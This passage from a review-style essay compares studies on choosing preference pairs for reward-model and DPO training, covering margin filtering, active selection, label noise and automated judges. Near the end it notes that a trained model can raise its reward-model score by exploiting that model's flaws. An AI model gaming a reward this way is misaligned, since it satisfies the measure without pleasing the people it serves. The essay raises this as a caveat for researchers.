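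The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred response. The last two columns give the best result among the subset sizes tried, and the last row uses DPO instead of a reward model.

| Model | Before | All pairs | Random subset | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
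| Mistral-7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 53.1% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

Training on filtered data gave win rates 5 to 11 points higher than training on all the data. With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and picking the best of six subsets could add 2 or 3 points by luck. That luck doesn't explain the lead over random subsets, because they were picked the same way. The best filtered subsets kept between 40% and 60% of the pairs. Lin and colleagues suspect that with stricter filters, a reward model learns too simple a version of what people want.

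Oddly, the reward models predicted human choices on the test set about as accurately with filtering as without it. Filtering did raise what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that a reward model gives to the response people preferred. A model can improve on this measure by becoming more confident, without ranking any more pairs correctly. Greater confidence also means larger differences in score, which could count for more in reinforcement learning relative to a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. This can't explain the DPO result, so the filter probably had some other benefit too.

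One possible explanation is the removal of wrong labels. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time on the 20% of pairs with the largest margins, but less than half the time on the 20% with the smallest. A reward model trained only on the smallest-margin pairs also scored below 50% on the test set, which is worse than guessing.

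Labels on exact ties would be right about half the time, so ties alone can't explain a lower rate. The first reward model had already been trained on these labels. If a label was wrong, it would have pushed the margin one way while the rest of the data pushed it the other, leaving the margin near zero. A small margin can therefore indicate a wrong label on a pair with a real quality gap. If so, the filter removed some mislabeled pairs as well as near-ties. It would still miss others, because it ignores the direction of the margin and keeps pairs where the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one.

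### Does it pay to choose pairs actively?

Active selection tries to use a limited number of labels on the most useful pairs. Oh and colleagues compared it with picking random pairs from the current model's own responses, in online DPO with the same number of labels. Their active method first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, meaning it gave its own responses a low probability. From these prompts, the method took the pairs with the largest reward margins implied by the model being trained. So although the method is "uncertainty-based", the comparison doesn't test whether close pairs are better.

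The table gives win rates against the starting model in the harmlessness experiments, for the two stronger judges. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% ± 2.8 | 72.7% ± 2.2 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% ± 2.9 | 72.7% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% ± 2.9 | 78.5% ± 5.2 |
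| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% ± 2.2 | 65.1% ± 3.1 |

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and with GPT-5-mini it did worse for all three models. Each round of choosing pairs and updating the model also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds compared with 9 for random pairs.

Active selection did help in some runs with the other two judges, where training on random pairs sometimes made the model collapse. With Beaver-7B as judge, Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and stayed level with active selection. Its win rate was 55% with random pairs and 76% with active selection. The standard deviations for random pairs were very large (16 points for accuracy) because the average mixes normal and collapsed runs. Oh and colleagues see active selection as a possible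 but expensive way to stabilise fragile models.

Xiao and colleagues got a large benefit from wide margins, but they measured those margins with a separate reward model, while Oh and colleagues used the model in training. Margins measured with the model in training are all zero at the start. Later, they are largest on pairs that the model already tells apart, from which it often has the least left to learn. A developer who wants wide quality gaps should therefore not measure them with the model being trained.

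### How far can the results be compared?

"Large gap" means something different in each study. Xiao and colleagues measure it relative to the spread of one model's responses, He and colleagues in points on a rating scale, and Gooding and Mansoor by human agreement. Four points on He and colleagues' scale could be a wider gap than five standard deviations for a model whose responses are all fairly good. The results are consistent with each other if the losing response needs to be clearly worse than the winning one but still one the trained model might write.

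Most of the outcomes also depend on automated judges, which can be badly wrong. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, all 16 sampled responses from the trained Gemma-2B were empty, yet the judge Beaver-7B still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time.

Together, all of AIR's recommendations raised scores by 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 6.8 on WildBench, which both use a language model as judge. The gains were smaller on two sets of tasks with checkable answers, at 1.6 points on the Eurus suite and 2.3 on LiveBench. Better pairs may help more with style and helpfulness than with correctness, or the judged gains may be inflated.

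Model size also limits these results. The largest chat models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters, although Gooding and Mansoor's reward model has 13 billion. A stronger model may produce fewer poor responses, and the lowest-scoring of five could then be too good to be useful as the rejected response.

### Wrong labels or small differences?

Why close pairs do badly matters to anyone paying for labels. If the problem is inaccurate labels, more votes or a better judge would make close pairs useful, but if the responses differ too little, even perfect labels wouldn't help much.

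None of these studies separates unreliable labels from small gaps. Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement pairs had unreliable labels and, presumably, small gaps. The same is true of Lin and colleagues' small-margin pairs, though some of those may have had wide gaps and wrong labels.

The earlier model of a noisy scorer gives a rough idea of which matters more. Suppose the scorer's errors vary as much as true quality, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. When two responses' scores are one standard deviation of the scores apart, like the closest pairs in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the average true gap is 0.35 log-odds and the scorer ranks 24% of pairs in the wrong order. At four standard deviations apart, the average true gap is 1.41 and the scorer gets only 0.2% wrong.

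Correcting every wrong label on the close pairs would raise the average gap in favour of the labelled winner from 0.35 to 0.49, still only about a third of the gap for the wide pairs. If what a model learns is proportional to this gap, wrong labels account for about 13% of the close pairs' shortfall, and small differences between the responses account for the rest. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, because learning may not be proportional to the gap and wrong labels would matter more with a worse scorer.

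Researchers could test this without training new models. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs used to train Xiao and colleagues' 84 models. If ArmoRM also scored those models' answers, no label could be wrong by the standard used to measure success. If the models trained on close pairs still did worst, the cause would have to be something other than wrong labels. But a model can raise its ArmoRM score by exploiting the reward model's flaws, so this would test whether wrong labels explain the result, not whether people like the answers.

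A second test would add errors to the wide pairs. If a developer reversed a random 24% of the labels on pairs four deviations apart, the average gap in favour of the labelled winner would fall to 0.74. The calculation predicts that a model would still learn more from these pairs than from close pairs with perfect labels. If the close pairs worked better, the case for buying more votes on them would be much stronger.

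In programming, tests can provide clean preference labels without a reward model. A developer could keep the same correct winner and compare losers that fail one of twenty tests with losers that fail ten or all twenty. Cai and colleagues made a fairly similar comparison, but they varied how probable the losing programs were rather than how many tests they failed.
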